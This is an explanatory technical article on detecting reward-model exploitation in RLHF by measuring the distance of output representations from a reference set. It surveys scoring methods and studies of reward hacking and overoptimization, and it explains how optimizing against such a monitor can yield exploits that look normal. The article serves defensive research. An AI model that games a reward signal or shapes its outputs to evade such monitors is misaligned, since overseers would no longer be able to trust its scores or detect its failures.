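# Distance in representation space as an alarm for outputs that exploit a reward model

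## Reward models, optimization against them, and the case for a distance alarm

A reward model is a neural network that scores a piece of text with a single number, meant to approximate a person's judgement of it. Chatbot developers train reward models on human preferences, then adjust a language model so that its outputs score higher, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because the score is only a proxy for what people want, with enough optimization it keeps rising while the outputs get worse, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimization. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists some of the symptoms: repeated text, sudden switches of language, strings of special characters, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a badly wrong answer.

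One proposed safeguard compares a network's internal activations for a new output with its activations for ordinary outputs, and raises an alarm when they are far apart. This assumes that an output that exploits the reward model will produce unusual activations despite its high score. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on where the scores come from and how an optimizer finds high ones.

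### How a reward model gets its scores

Annotators read a prompt $x$ and two answers to it, and mark the one they prefer. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of pairwise comparisons. If the network gives answer $y$ the score $r(x,y)$, the model sets the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

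An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and an answer that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Training minimizes $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over the dataset, where $r$ is the reward model's score, $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ is the rejected one. The loss on a pair is 0.13 when the chosen answer scores two points higher than the rejected one and 2.13 when it scores two points lower.

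The network is normally a language model with a small extra layer on top. In the standard design, as Lambert describes it, the model processes the prompt and the answer, and the extra layer converts the vector of activations at the last token into the score. That vector is a *representation*, meaning the activations that a network computes for an input at a given layer. It often has thousands of coordinates, which the extra layer reduces to a single number.

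The loss depends only on the difference between the scores within each pair in the dataset, so it does not directly constrain the score of a text unlike anything the annotators saw. The network will still score such a text by extrapolation.

### Two ways to push on the score

The simplest optimizer is best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from the language model, scores them all, and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the language model's weights. Reinforcement learning updates those weights over many thousands of rounds. In each round, the language model (called the "policy" in this literature) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely.

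To say how far either method has moved from the starting model $\pi_0$, researchers use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the new policy $\pi$ gives every answer the same probability as the old policy $\pi_0$ did, and it grows as $\pi$ gives more probability to answers that $\pi_0$ rarely gave. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. Most RLHF systems subtract a multiple of this divergence from the reward to keep the policy close to $\pi_0$.

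Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL divergence of best-of-N from the original model is at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is 5.24 nats at N = 512. They also showed that this bound is nearly exact when every individual answer is very unlikely, as with long texts. Many papers treat it as the exact divergence in all cases, but it can be far too high. For a model with only two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large N gets.

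Their derivation also limits how much best-of-N can favor an exploit. Let $F(y)$ be the chance that a random draw scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two answers tie, best-of-N returns $y$ with probability $F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$, which is at most N times the ordinary probability of $y$. So an exploit that the starting model writes once in a million draws will win at most about one best-of-512 selection in 2,000. Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling. With a KL penalty of weight $\lambda$, the ideal end point of training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the answer's score. At $\lambda = 0.5$, a ten-point lead in score multiplies the relative odds by nearly 500 million. An alarm on best-of-N will therefore mostly see outputs that the starting model already produced, if rarely,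 whereas reinforcement learning may produce outputs that the starting model would practically never have written.

### Why the winner tends to be over-scored

Suppose that the true quality of a model's answers to some prompt follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. The errors average zero across all answers, but choosing the highest-scoring answer favors positive errors. Because quality and error have the same distribution, on average half of that answer's score is error. With 512 sampled answers, the highest-scoring one has, on average, a score of about 4.3 and a true quality of about 2.15.

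That is disappointing but harmless, since 2.15 is still much better than a random answer. In the second case, one answer in 1,000 is an exploit with a true quality of −2 and a score of 8. The table shows the results for both cases.

| N | KL bound (nats) | Mean true quality of the winner, ordinary error only | Chance that the N draws contain an exploit | Mean true quality of the winner, with exploits |
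|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.4% | 0.72 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.25 | 1.6% | 1.20 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.66 | 6.2% | 1.43 |
| 512 | 5.24 | 2.15 | 40% | 0.49 |
| 2,048 | 6.63 | 2.43 | 87% | −1.43 |

More search always improves quality when the reward model makes only ordinary errors. If the pool also contains exploits, quality rises with more search and then collapses, even though the reward model is the same in every row. An alarm that removed only the exploits would bring the values in the last column back to those in the third.

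### The measured rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, first measured this curve carefully. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and called its score the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized against the proxies while recording the gold reward.

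The gold reward rose and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

with constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that depend on the reward model and on the method. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back to zero gain at $d = \alpha/\beta$, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. They settled on its form using N up to 1,000 and then checked it at N up to 60,000, about 10 nats. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their gold reward fell more slowly.

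Gao and colleagues show that normally distributed error that is independent of quality cannot cause the fall in gold reward, because the expected gold reward then rises whenever the proxy score does, as in the third column of the table. They expected the main cause to be the reward model's failure outside its training distribution. In their example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the network may learn that longer is always better, and an optimizer will then lengthen answers past the point where that holds. The distance alarm is based on this explanation, but it was an interpretation. The experiment recorded scores and KL divergence, and did not test whether the over-scored answers lay outside the proxy's training data.

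Later work has found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. These methods have no separate reward model, so an alarm for them would have to use the policy's own activations.

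More preference data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved that, in an idealized model of the problem, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and best-of-N up to 8,192, and the predicted form fitted the peak gains closely. They went from 600 comparisons to 300,000, which raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. A developer who wants to optimize much harder therefore can't count on buying enough labels to make it safe, which is one reason to look for a way to detect the failures instead.

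### The alarm, and how to grade it

KL divergence is an obvious candidate for a warning signal, and developers do watch it, but it is crude. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-N for the same amount of optimization. They also point out that a policy can drift in ways unrelated to reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) similarly object that KL divergence adds up every change in probability regardless of what it means. They argue that strong optimization moves outputs into regions that the evaluator's training data covered thinly, where the proxy breaks down. If so, it makes sense to measure how thinly the data cover the region where an output lands.

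To build a *distance alarm*, an operator collects a *reference set* of ordinary outputs and records their representations. For each new output, the operator computes a *distance score* that grows as the output's representation becomes less like the reference set, and flags the output if the score passes a fixed threshold. A common choice of score is Mahalanobis distance, which scales each direction by how much the reference set varies along it. This method is attractive because it needs only normal examples. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on labelled activations, also needs examples of bad outputs, and these aren't available for exploits that no optimizer has found yet.

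At a given threshold, an alarm's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad outputs it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable outputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on a single threshold, is the chance that a random bad output gets a higher distance score than a random acceptable one. For example, suppose three bad outputs have distances of 9, 7 and 3, and four acceptable ones have distances of 6, 5, 4 and 2. The bad output has the higher distance in nine of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A threshold of 6.5 flags two of the three bad outputs and no acceptable ones, but a threshold low enough to flag the third would also flag three of the four acceptable ones. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 means that acceptable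 outputs tend to get higher distance scores than bad ones.

Treating reward hacking as an anomaly to detect goes back at least to Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained reinforcement-learning agents with nine faulty reward functions in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, blood-sugar control and an Atari game. The true reward dropped in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the agents' behaviour also changed abruptly. In one traffic simulation that rewarded high average speed, small networks merged their car onto the highway, but larger ones parked it on the ramp, which kept traffic on the main road fast and left the passenger stuck.

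Because such jumps give little warning, Pan and colleagues proposed a benchmark called Polynomaly. A detector receives a trusted policy that people have checked and must classify another policy as acceptable or problematic. The baseline detectors measured how differently the two policies would act in the same situations, using a distance between their distributions over actions. These detectors did not use internal representations, and they classified whole policies instead of single outputs.

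The AUROCs ranged from 45.2% to 88.9%, and every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. On the epidemic task, averaging one divergence over time gave 45.2%, slightly worse than chance, while taking the range of a closely related one gave 88.1%. That task had only 13 policies, 6 of them problematic, which makes 42 pairs of a problematic and an acceptable policy, so reversing the ranking of one pair changes the AUROC by more than two points. Still, the choice of distance mattered a lot, and there was no way to tell from the trusted policy alone which one to choose.

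### Three uses of the same number

An operator can use a distance score to flag a single output, then withhold it, send it to a person for review, or drop it from a best-of-N pool. An operator can also average the score over many outputs at each stage of training to monitor the run, and a sudden rise would be a reason to stop or go back to an earlier version. Or the developer can subtract a multiple of the score from the reward, so that training penalizes distance directly. The survey by Wang and colleagues covers detectors at several of these stages, including the Cluster Separation Index, which flags extreme outliers in the compressed latent space of a reward model trained with a method called InfoRM.

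The uses of a detector differ in how strongly they select for outputs that evade it. If an operator only flags finished outputs, the policy gets no feedback. A best-of-N system that discards flagged candidates and takes the best of the rest selects for high-scoring outputs that fall below the detector's threshold, and this selection gets stronger as N grows. Stopping rules add weaker pressure by affecting which training run survives. A penalty applies pressure at every update. Pan and colleagues suggested putting detectors into the training objective and warned that such detectors would need to withstand attack, because the policy would be optimizing against them. Good results from flagging a fixed set of outputs are therefore weak evidence that a penalty will work.

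### The four premises

The case for a distance alarm comes down to four claims. They are separate, and evidence for one is often silent on the others.

1. Outputs that a reward model badly over-scores lie outside the data on which that model is reliable. If it also makes large errors on ordinary-looking text, no measure of strangeness will find those errors.
2. The chosen distance ranks the over-scored outputs above acceptable ones. Being outside the data in some sense is not enough, since a good answer can be unusual too.
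3. An optimizer cannot remove the distance without losing the unearned reward. Otherwise pressure on the alarm produces exploits that look normal.
4. The people running the system can act on the alarm at a tolerable cost, counting the good outputs they lose and the hours they spend on false alarms.

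## How distance and density are measured inside a network

A distance alarm uses a formula to turn a representation into a single number. Let $h$ be the representation of a new output, a vector of $d$ activations, and let $h_1,\dots,h_n$ be the representations of the reference set. The simplest formula is the Euclidean distance from $h$ to the mean of $h_1,\dots,h_n$. It weights all directions equally, which works poorly for neural networks because their activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others.

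### Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. Let $\mu$ be the mean of the reference set and $\Sigma$ its covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Then

$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}.$$

Suppose a representation has two uncorrelated coordinates, with a reference mean of zero and variances of 9 and 0.25. The point (3, 0) has a Euclidean distance of 3 from the mean, which is one standard deviation in that direction, so its Mahalanobis distance is 1. The point (0, 2) is closer in Euclidean distance, at 2, but the standard deviation in its direction is 0.5, so its Mahalanobis distance is 4.

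If the reference set follows a Gaussian (normal) distribution, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom. With two coordinates, 99% of reference outputs have a $D^2$ below 9.21, so an alarm set at that threshold has a 1% false-positive rate. The point (3, 0) has a $D^2$ of 1, and 61% of reference outputs have a larger value. The point (0, 2) has a $D^2$ of 16, and only about one reference output in 3,000 has a larger value. The alarm therefore flags only (0, 2), even though its Euclidean distance is smaller.

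Under the same assumption, distance and density are interchangeable. The Gaussian density is $p(h) = (2\pi)^{-d/2}\,|\Sigma|^{-1/2}\,e^{-D(h)^2/2}$, and taking logarithms gives

$$-\log p(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}D(h)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log|\Sigma| + \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

The last two terms are the same for every output, so ranking by distance and ranking by negative log density give the same order.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) brought this score into deep learning in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They worked with image classifiers, fitted one Gaussian to each class with a covariance shared by all, and scored an image by its distance to the nearest class mean. They justified this by showing that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance imply class probabilities of exactly the form that a classifier's output layer computes. The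 Gaussian assumption is therefore compatible with a trained classifier, but this does not show that the features are Gaussian. In one test, the ordinary images were small photographs of animals and vehicles, and the abnormal ones were house numbers. At a threshold that flagged 5% of the ordinary images, the plain distance caught 54.5% of the house numbers. Combining several layers and slightly perturbing each input raised this to 96.4%.

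A reward model has no classes, so an alarm for it usually fits a single Gaussian to the representations of all reference outputs, which is a stronger assumption than one Gaussian per class. *Rainproof* (2022) shows translation models whose hidden features form several clusters, which violates this assumption. Suppose half of the reference outputs are code and half are prose, and that along one coordinate they cluster around −5 and +5, each with a standard deviation of 1. The overall mean is 0 and the variance is 26. A point at 0, where there are almost no reference outputs, gets a Mahalanobis distance of 0, while typical code gets about 1.

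### Thousands of dimensions

Two-dimensional examples also mislead about where samples lie in high dimensions. For a Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, the squared distance $D^2$ has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2d}$. With 4,096 activations, a common size for language models, the mean is 4,096 and the standard deviation is about 90, so 99% of samples have a distance between 62.2 and 65.8. They lie in a thin shell, and essentially none are near the centre, even though the density is highest there.

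An output exactly at the reference mean would thus be extraordinarily unusual, and an alarm that flags only large distances would rate it the most normal output possible. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, discuss a striking case of the same kind. An image model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gives a higher density to house numbers than to its own training data, yet it never generates anything that looks like a house number. They propose testing for membership of the *typical set*, the region where $-\log p(h)$ is close to its average value $H$, the entropy:

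$$\big|-\log p(h) - H\big| \le \epsilon .$$

For a Gaussian this becomes $\tfrac12|D(h)^2 - d| \le \epsilon$, a two-sided test that rejects outputs too close to the mean or too far from it. An operator can build a two-sided test without any theory by flagging outputs whose distances fall below the 0.5th percentile or above the 99.5th percentile of a held-out sample of ordinary outputs. Testing both sides loses some sensitivity to outputs far from the mean.

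The test cannot catch abnormal outputs whose typical set lies inside that of the reference distribution, as Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) adds that the idea is hard to extend beyond simple distributions, such as those with independent components. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (2022) describes one way around this, which is to map the data to a Gaussian first and look for the shell that forms its typical set.

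The shell in real networks is also much thicker than the theory predicts. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared the lengths of an image classifier's feature vectors with those of samples from the fitted Gaussian. The simulated lengths hardly varied, but the real ones had heavy tails and differed a lot between classes. A chi-squared cutoff therefore predicts the false-positive rate poorly in practice, and held-out data give a better estimate.

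Large deviations are also harder to detect in high dimensions. Suppose an exploit shifts the representation by five standard deviations in a single direction and is otherwise ordinary. The shift adds 25 to the expected squared distance. This would set off the alarm almost every time with two coordinates, but with 4,096 the squared distance already has a standard deviation of about 90, and the AUROC is only 0.58. Even a shift of 15 standard deviations would set off an alarm with a 1% false-positive rate only a little more than half the time. A detector that measured distance only along the shifted direction would catch either shift easily, but the appeal of the distance alarm was that it didn't require knowing that direction.

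### Estimating the covariance

The operator must estimate the covariance matrix from the reference set, and for 4,096 activations it has about 8.4 million distinct entries. If the reference set has no more outputs than there are activations, the estimated variance is zero in some directions, so the estimated matrix has no inverse to use as $\Sigma^{-1}$.

When there are more reference outputs ($n$) than activations ($d$), the covariance matrix can be inverted, but the inverse is biased. The sample understates the variance in some directions by chance, and inversion gives those directions too much weight. For Gaussian data, the squared distance of a fresh ordinary output averages roughly $d\,n/(n-d)$ instead of $d$. If $n$ is twice $d$, that average is about $2d$, while the outputs used for the fit still average about $d$. A threshold set on the fitted outputs would therefore flag practically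 every new output. The bias shrinks slowly as $n$ grows, and with 100,000 reference outputs and 4,096 activations, about a third of fresh ordinary outputs would still exceed the theoretical 99% cutoff. The threshold should be set on ordinary outputs that were not used in the fit.

Shrinkage reduces the problem by mixing the estimated covariance $S$ with a multiple of the identity matrix:

$$\Sigma_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,S + \alpha\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(S)}{d}\,I.$$

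Shrinkage pulls all the variances towards their average, so none stays close to zero. The Ledoit-Wolf method chooses the amount of shrinkage, $\alpha$, from the data to minimize the expected error of the estimated covariance matrix. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) uses this method in a detector for jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's safety training, because it gives a matrix that is safe to invert.

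Shrinkage can also suppress a correct alarm. In the two-coordinate example, $\alpha = 0.1$ changes the variances from 9 and 0.25 to 8.56 and 0.69. The squared distance of (0, 2) falls from 16 to 5.8, below the cutoff of 9.21. This is an improvement if the small variance was a sampling accident, but the detector loses a useful signal if the second activation really is nearly constant on ordinary outputs.

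Another way to cope with a shortage of data is to keep only the directions in which the reference set varies. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, did this for one of their scores, a likelihood ratio between two Gaussians, because they had few samples compared with the number of activations. This makes the score computable, but the score doesn't measure movement in directions where the reference set doesn't vary, and an exploit might well cause such movement.

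### Relative and normalized distances

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found the hiding effect in a real network. They rewrote the squared distance as a sum over the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which are uncorrelated directions:

$$D(h)^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{\ell_j^2}{\lambda_j},$$

where $\ell_j$ is the displacement from the mean along direction $j$ and $\lambda_j$ is the variance in that direction. In a classifier trained on 100 kinds of object and tested on ten others, only the 120 directions with the largest variance separated ordinary images from abnormal ones. The remaining directions looked the same for both, but they contributed a large part of the sum and swamped the difference.

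Their remedy was to subtract a second squared distance, measured to a background Gaussian:

$$D_{\text{rel}}(h) = D(h;\mu,\Sigma)^2 - D(h;\mu_0,\Sigma_0)^2 .$$

For a classifier, the background Gaussian is fitted to all the classes together. Directions in which the two Gaussians are similar cancel out, and the AUROC in this test rose from 0.75 to 0.81. With a pretrained network fine-tuned on the ordinary images, however, the plain distance did about as well or slightly better on most of the benchmarks. This result matters for reward models because they are also fine-tuned.

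Text generators have no classes to pool, so Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, fitted the background to a broad sample of web text. They trained a summarizer on BBC articles and tested whether they could use its input representations to distinguish CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC ones. The AUROC was 0.65 with the plain distance and 0.83 with the relative one. The relative distance does not always help. On legal texts given to a translation model, the relative distance of the input scored 0.39, which is worse than chance and worse than the plain distance at 0.51. The legal texts shared many words with the training data, so they may not have been very foreign to the model. Johnston and colleagues tried a simplified relative distance on language-model activations, found it clearly worse than the plain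 one, and dropped it.

If both Gaussians have the same mean and variance along some direction, a displacement in that direction adds nothing to the relative score, however large it is. The score measures only whether an output looks more like the background than like the reference set, so it can miss an exploit that looks like neither.

Müller and Hein's simpler correction divides each feature vector by its length, $\hat h = h/\lVert h\rVert$, before fitting the Gaussian and before scoring. In the networks where Mahalanobis distance worked badly, the score mostly tracked vector length, so abnormal images with short vectors were scored as ordinary. These included images of a single flat colour, which activate the network only weakly. Across 44 image models, normalization cut the share of abnormal images missed from 42.5% to 34.9% on average, at a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary images.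 *MahaVar* (2026) builds on this version by also using the spread of an image's distances to the different class means, a measure with no direct counterpart in a reward model.

Normalization carries a particular risk for reward models. The final layer computes the score as a weighted sum of the last token's activations, so doubling the length of that vector doubles the sum. An optimizer might raise the reward partly by lengthening the vector, and a normalized distance would miss this change. Many networks limit the problem by rescaling their activations just before the final layer. Where they don't, it would be sensible to track the vector's length separately.

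### Neighbours and local density

Other scores avoid the Gaussian assumption by comparing a new output with individual reference outputs. The k-nearest-neighbour distance is

$$r_k(h) = \lVert \hat h - \hat h_{(k)} \rVert,$$

where $\hat h_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest normalized representation in the reference set. It is also a rough density estimate. A ball of radius $r_k$ around the new output contains $k$ of the $n$ reference outputs, so the density there is about $k/(nV_d r_k^d)$, with $V_d$ the volume of a unit ball. A larger radius means a lower density. In the example of code and prose, this score would correctly flag the empty middle.

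Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested nearest-neighbor distance on image classifiers whose features failed a statistical test for normality. With a standard classifier of small photographs, it missed 29% of abnormal images at a 5% false-positive rate, against 38% for Mahalanobis distance. It needs no matrix inversion, and a random 1% of the reference images worked almost as well as the full set. Because it never rescales individual directions, it assumes that plain Euclidean distance between normalized vectors is meaningful. In the paper's largest test, leaving out normalization raised the miss rate by 61 percentage points. Müller and Hein's normalized Mahalanobis distance later beat nearest-neighbor distance on average, so much of the earlier advantage may have come from normalization.

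The threshold can come from the reference set alone. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which is to compute the distance from each reference point to its own $k$-th nearest neighbour and set the threshold at the value that a chosen share of these distances exceeds.

Kernel density estimation places a small bump on every reference point and averages the bumps:

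$$\hat f(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\!\big(-\lVert h-h_i\rVert^2/\sigma^2\big).$$

The kernel density estimate $\hat f(h)$ used here omits a constant that doesn't affect the ranking, and the distance score is $-\log \hat f(h)$. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) applied this estimate to the last hidden layer of image classifiers, using only training images of the class that the network predicted. The method assumes that one bandwidth $\sigma$ suits the whole space. A bandwidth that is too small turns the estimate into isolated spikes, and one that is too large hides real gaps in the data. Far from all the data, the kernel centred on the nearest point dominates, and the score becomes little more than the squared distance to that point.

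A single threshold on distance or density also causes trouble when ordinary outputs are tightly packed in one region and scattered in another. The *local outlier factor*, which Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000, compares each point's density with that of its neighbours. Let $N_k(h)$ be the $k$ nearest reference points and $r_k(o)$ the distance from a reference point $o$ to its own $k$-th neighbour. Then

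$$\mathrm{lrd}(h) = \Big[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(h)} \max\{r_k(o), \lVert h-o\rVert\}\Big]^{-1}, \qquad \mathrm{LOF}(h) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(h)} \frac{\mathrm{lrd}(o)}{\mathrm{lrd}(h)}.$$

Local reachability density (lrd) measures how crowded a point's surroundings are, and a local outlier factor (LOF) near 1 means that the point is about as crowded as its neighbours. A new point 0.5 away from a cluster with typical gaps of 0.1 gets a LOF of about 5, but the same distance from a cluster with gaps of 1 would be unremarkable. Because LOF compares a point only with its neighbours, a point in a thinly covered region can get a normal score. This is a drawback if the reward model is unreliable where its data are thin.

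The choice between these formulas may matter less than it seems. Johnston and colleagues computed AUROCs for Mahalanobis distance and LOF on many combinations of dataset and layer. The two sets of results had a correlation of 0.97, so the two scores usually did poorly on the same datasets.

### Normalizing flows and trained copies

A normalizing flow is a neural network that learns an invertible map $f$ from the data to a simple distribution $p_Z$, typically a Gaussian. The density of a representation is then

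$$\log p(h) = \log p_Z\big(f(h)\big) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right|.$$

The second term accounts for how much the map stretches or squeezes space near $h$. Given enough training data, a flow can fit clusters and curved shapes that a single Gaussian can't. This flexibility does not guarantee better detection. In the 2021 experiments by Ren and colleagues, replacing the Gaussians with flows raised the AUROC of the plain score from 0.749 to 0.761 but lowered the AUROC of the relative score from 0.810 to 0.783.

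Even a perfect density estimate depends on the coordinates used. Suppose an activation $z$ follows a standard normal distribution and a later layer computes $e^z$, which preserves all the information in $z$. The density of $z$ is highest at 0 and much lower at −2, two standard deviations away. But the corresponding values of $e^z$ have equal density, and the value corresponding to $z = -1$ has a higher density than either. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) argues from cases like this that a sound anomaly detector should give the same answer after any continuous, invertible change of coordinates, but density does not. Linear changes of coordinates don't affect Mahalanobis distance, because the covariance adjusts to match, but nonlinear changes can. Moving the detector to another layer can therefore change which outputs look anomalous, even if both layers carry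 the same information.

Prediction error takes a different route. The developer trains a second network $g$ to reproduce the representation $h(x)$ that a fixed network computes for a text $x$, using reference texts only. The distance score is

$$s(x) = \lVert g(x) - h(x)\rVert^2 .$$

The copy was trained only on the reference texts, so its errors should be larger on other texts. Later work uses this error as a score to choose among best-of-N samples. The method relies on the copy generalizing badly, which depends on the copy's design and training. If both networks are linear and gradient descent fits the copy perfectly on the reference texts, its errors come only from the part of an input that is not a linear combination of the reference inputs. A combination of reference inputs with ten times the usual amount of some feature would therefore produce no error, although Mahalanobis distance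 would flag it. Deep networks are less predictable, and a high error can also mean that a text is hard to represent.

### Layer, token and pooling

The same formula works better at some layers than at others. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, fitted a Gaussian to the token representations at each layer of three language models, then checked whether an unacceptable sentence got a lower density than a nearly identical acceptable one. The best layer was the 9th of 12 in one model, the 11th in another and the 6th in the third. Accuracy fell sharply at the last layer in all three, probably because that layer is specialized for predicting missing words.

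In the best of the three models, grammatical errors raised the score at earlier layers than errors of meaning, such as a house eating a sandwich. Implausible sentences, such as a customer serving a waitress, did not stand out at any intermediate layer. A fluent but factually wrong answer seems closer to the implausible sentences than to the ungrammatical ones, so an alarm based on this score may miss persuasive errors. At the lower layers, the score mostly followed word frequency, with common words near the centre of the Gaussian and rare ones at the edge. An alarm at those layers would tend to flag rare vocabulary and pass bland repetition, which is one way it could rank good outputs as more suspicious than bad ones.

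Lee and colleagues used a weighted sum of the scores from all layers instead of picking one layer. They learned the weights from validation examples, which normally have to include some abnormal ones. A distance alarm was supposed to work without abnormal examples, but Lee and colleagues also reported good results after tuning on ordinary data alone.

A text has one vector per token, and the operator must reduce these to a single score. The last token is a natural choice for a reward model because its vector determines the reward. But that vector mixes information from the prompt and the answer, so an ordinary answer to an odd prompt may look distant. In 2022, Ren and colleagues averaged the token vectors of the input and the output separately. For the CNN and Daily Mail articles, the plain distance had an AUROC of 0.94 on the summaries and 0.65 on the articles.

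An average over few tokens fluctuates more than an average over many, so short answers can look distant merely because they are short. Summing a score over tokens, as Li and colleagues did, has the opposite bias and penalizes long answers. Averaging can also erase the anomaly. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two tokens per text. Ordinary texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), abnormal texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1), and both kinds average to about (0, 0).

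Their method learns a set of directions and, for each one, gives more weight to tokens whose vectors point that way. It reduces to ordinary Mahalanobis distance when the weights are equal and the set of directions is full. They tested it on a summarizer trained on BBC articles, using four other text collections as the abnormal data. The table gives averages over the four collections, including the share of abnormal texts missed when the detector flags 5% of ordinary texts.

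| Score | AUROC, input | Missed, input | AUROC, output | Missed, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, averaged tokens | 0.884 | 39.7% | 0.860 | 41.5% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.804 | 60.6% | 0.885 | 39.0% |
| AP-OOD | 0.989 | 4.7% | 0.964 | 16.3% |

Mahalanobis distance does better than nearest neighbours on inputs and slightly worse on outputs, but the change in pooling affects the results much more than the choice between the two methods. All of these tests measure how well a method detects text from a different source, which is easier than detecting text that a reward model has scored too highly.

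### The reference set

Every score measures how unusual an output is relative to a reference set, so the choice of set determines what the alarm detects. The answers in the preference data are the obvious choice for detecting outputs outside the reward model's training distribution. Distance from the starting language model's samples shows how far optimization has moved the outputs, but much of that movement may be improvement. Answers that people have checked and approved come closest to the real goal, but they are expensive, and a few thousand are too few to estimate a full covariance matrix reliably.

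Li and colleagues found that about 1,000 sentences were enough, but each sentence supplied about 15 token vectors, or roughly 20 vectors for each of the 768 activations. At the same ratio, a detector that uses one vector per answer from a model with 4,096 activations would need about 80,000 answers.

If people wrote the reference answers and a model wrote the answers under test, part of the distance will reflect the difference between human and machine writing rather than reward hacking. A narrow reference set causes a similar problem, because every poem will look suspicious if the set contains no poetry.

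### What "manifold distance" can mean

Papers on this subject often describe bad outputs as "off the manifold". The idea is that ordinary data occupy a thin, curved surface $M$ within the space of all possible activations, and that the distance to it is

$$\operatorname{dist}(h, M) = \min_{m\in M} \lVert h-m\rVert .$$

Nobody has a description of $M$ for a language model, only a finite number of points presumed to lie on or near it. In practice, distance from the manifold means one of the scores above, which do not all approximate the same quantity. Suppose the manifold is a circle, and the reference points lie along all of it except one short stretch. The centre of the circle is far from the manifold, but its Mahalanobis distance is small because it is close to the reference mean. A point in the empty stretch is on the manifold but far from its nearest neighbours. Whether that point should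 raise an alarm depends on whether the reward model interpolates well across the gap, which cannot be determined from distance alone.

Feinman and colleagues assumed that adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to fool a classifier, lie off the data manifold, and they used kernel density as a proxy for distance from it. When they tracked a few images through an attack, the density under the correct class fell step by step while the density under the wrong class rose. They warned that the method may fail when an image is very near the wrong class's part of the manifold, so they added a separate measure of the network's uncertainty for such cases.

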